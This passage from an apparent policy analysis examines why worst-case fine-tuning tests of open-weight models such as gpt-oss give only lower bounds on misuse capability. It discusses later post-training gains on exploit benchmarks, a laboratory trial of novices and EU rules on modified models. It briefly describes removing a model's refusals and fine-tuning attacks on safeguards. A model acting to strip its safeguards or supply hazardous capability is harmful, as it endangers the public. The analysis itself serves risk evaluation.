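A worst-case test therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. OpenAI says its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds on the model's capability. The tester's score can serve as an upper bound only for people whose data, methods, tools and computing power are no better than the tester's.

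That condition holds for many derivatives. OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning system, which few outsiders could match. Most people who fine-tune an open model spend far less and want something harmless, such as a different tone. Models are also slow to learn new facts in short training runs, as Deep Ignorance showed. Someone with a small budget and an ordinary dataset is unlikely to greatly exceed OpenAI's result by supervised fine-tuning.

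The argument is much weaker for large efforts. Continued pretraining can add knowledge when the text is plentiful and varied, as EntiGraph and Active Reading showed, but OpenAI didn't try it, though not for lack of money. At about $4 per H100 hour, the price used in the protein study, $1 million, the bottom of a seven-figure budget, would pay for about 250,000 hours. That is about 12 percent of the 2.1 million hours used to train gpt-oss-120b on trillions of tokens, so it would cover hundreds of billions of tokens, far more than RedSage's training used. Obtaining suitable hazardous text would be much harder, as O'Brien and colleagues argue, but OpenAI's study didn't measure that difficulty.

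METR points out that OpenAI's threat model also omits the case where a biology start-up does major retraining for its own legitimate purposes and then releases the weights. Someone with few resources could start from that model and would only need to remove its refusals, so the cost of the retraining would offer no protection.

With retrieval, a model can look up facts without being trained on them. The gpt-oss study partly covers this, because its biology model could search the web. But search tools improve, and someone could give the model a private collection of documents instead. The study measured its upper limit with one browser and simple software, so that limit doesn't apply to these cases.

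Methods also improve after release. Z.ai, for example, built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training. On a benchmark that measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On another benchmark, with 869 tasks, the number of successful exploits within two hours rose from 29 to 105. Z.ai writes that these abilities grew faster than it expected.

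Extra training hardly changed gpt-oss's cyber scores, and a ceiling based on the few points OpenAI gained would have been far too low for GLM-5.2. The gain in GLM-5.2 lies mostly in skill at long tasks rather than in new facts. Nobody published a worst-case test of GLM-5.2, so we can't know whether one would have found the same potential. Z.ai had a frontier developer's staff and resources, but GLM-5.2 was already open-weight, so a group with comparable resources could in principle have done the same training.

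The result of a release test therefore needs to come with a description of the attacker it covers.

| Condition | What OpenAI tested | What could exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public, internal and synthetic tasks, many requiring expertise to assemble | A large domain corpus, or the text that filtering removed |
| Compute | A budget of roughly seven figures, spent mainly on reinforcement learning | Major retraining by a company |
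| Tools | A web browser or a terminal, with simple supporting software | Specialized software, several cooperating models or private documents |
| Date | The methods and rival models of mid-2025 | Later training methods and stronger models for writing training text |

The date also affects the comparison with other models. Wallace and colleagues give considerable weight to marginal risk, the risk gpt-oss adds beyond that of models people can already download. They also warn that a series of releases could each add little risk but together make open models dangerous. If ten releases each raised the best open score by two points, each would look like a small advance, but together they would add 20 points. Developers therefore need a fixed, public threshold as well as a comparison with the latest rival.

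### Answering questions and working in a laboratory

All of the biology tests so far measure a model's text answers. Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step in a long process that also includes obtaining materials and making and testing a biological agent. Her team can test parts of this process but finds it very hard to measure the risk from start to finish.

The best direct evidence on practical ability comes from a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 language models and the rest with only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2 percent of the novices who had the models and 6.6 percent of those who didn't.

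This result should make us cautious about treating high test scores as evidence of practical ability. Models of that period could match or beat experts on several written tests, but access to such models did not visibly help beginners finish the work. Handling equipment, noticing that a step has gone wrong and keeping to a schedule may matter more than knowing the right answer.

But too few people succeeded for the trial to show that the models were useless. The percentages correspond to about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A conventional 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better. The success rate with the models could be anywhere from about a fifth of the rate without them to almost three times that rate. A trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate more often than not.

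It also tested novices using mid-2025 models that had no special training for the task. A trained biologist might gain more from the same model, or less. The result is only weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and neither it nor the gpt-oss study can set an upper limit on what derivatives could do. It is mainly useful for showing that a rise in a fine-tuned model's test score, such as the one OpenAI produced, could correspond to a much smaller change in what a person can do, or to none.

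### European rules on modified models

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, covers fine-tuning in its safety and security chapter. Companies that sign the code commit to using safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and to taking into account how they distribute the model. They also commit to evaluating the model's capabilities with methods as strong as those a realistic misuser would have. These commitments come close to requiring a test like OpenAI's, but each company judges what a realistic misuser could do.

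The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which EU law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Some very capable open models may be close to that threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, and it was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold before counting any post-training.

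Under separate guidelines from the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. This spares small businesses a lot of paperwork, but the threshold is very high for adding knowledge. RedSage and even WikiExpert, with its trillion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia, fell well short of it. The biology start-up in METR's example could therefore teach a model a great deal about its field and publish the weights without becoming responsible, under these guidelines, for testing the result.
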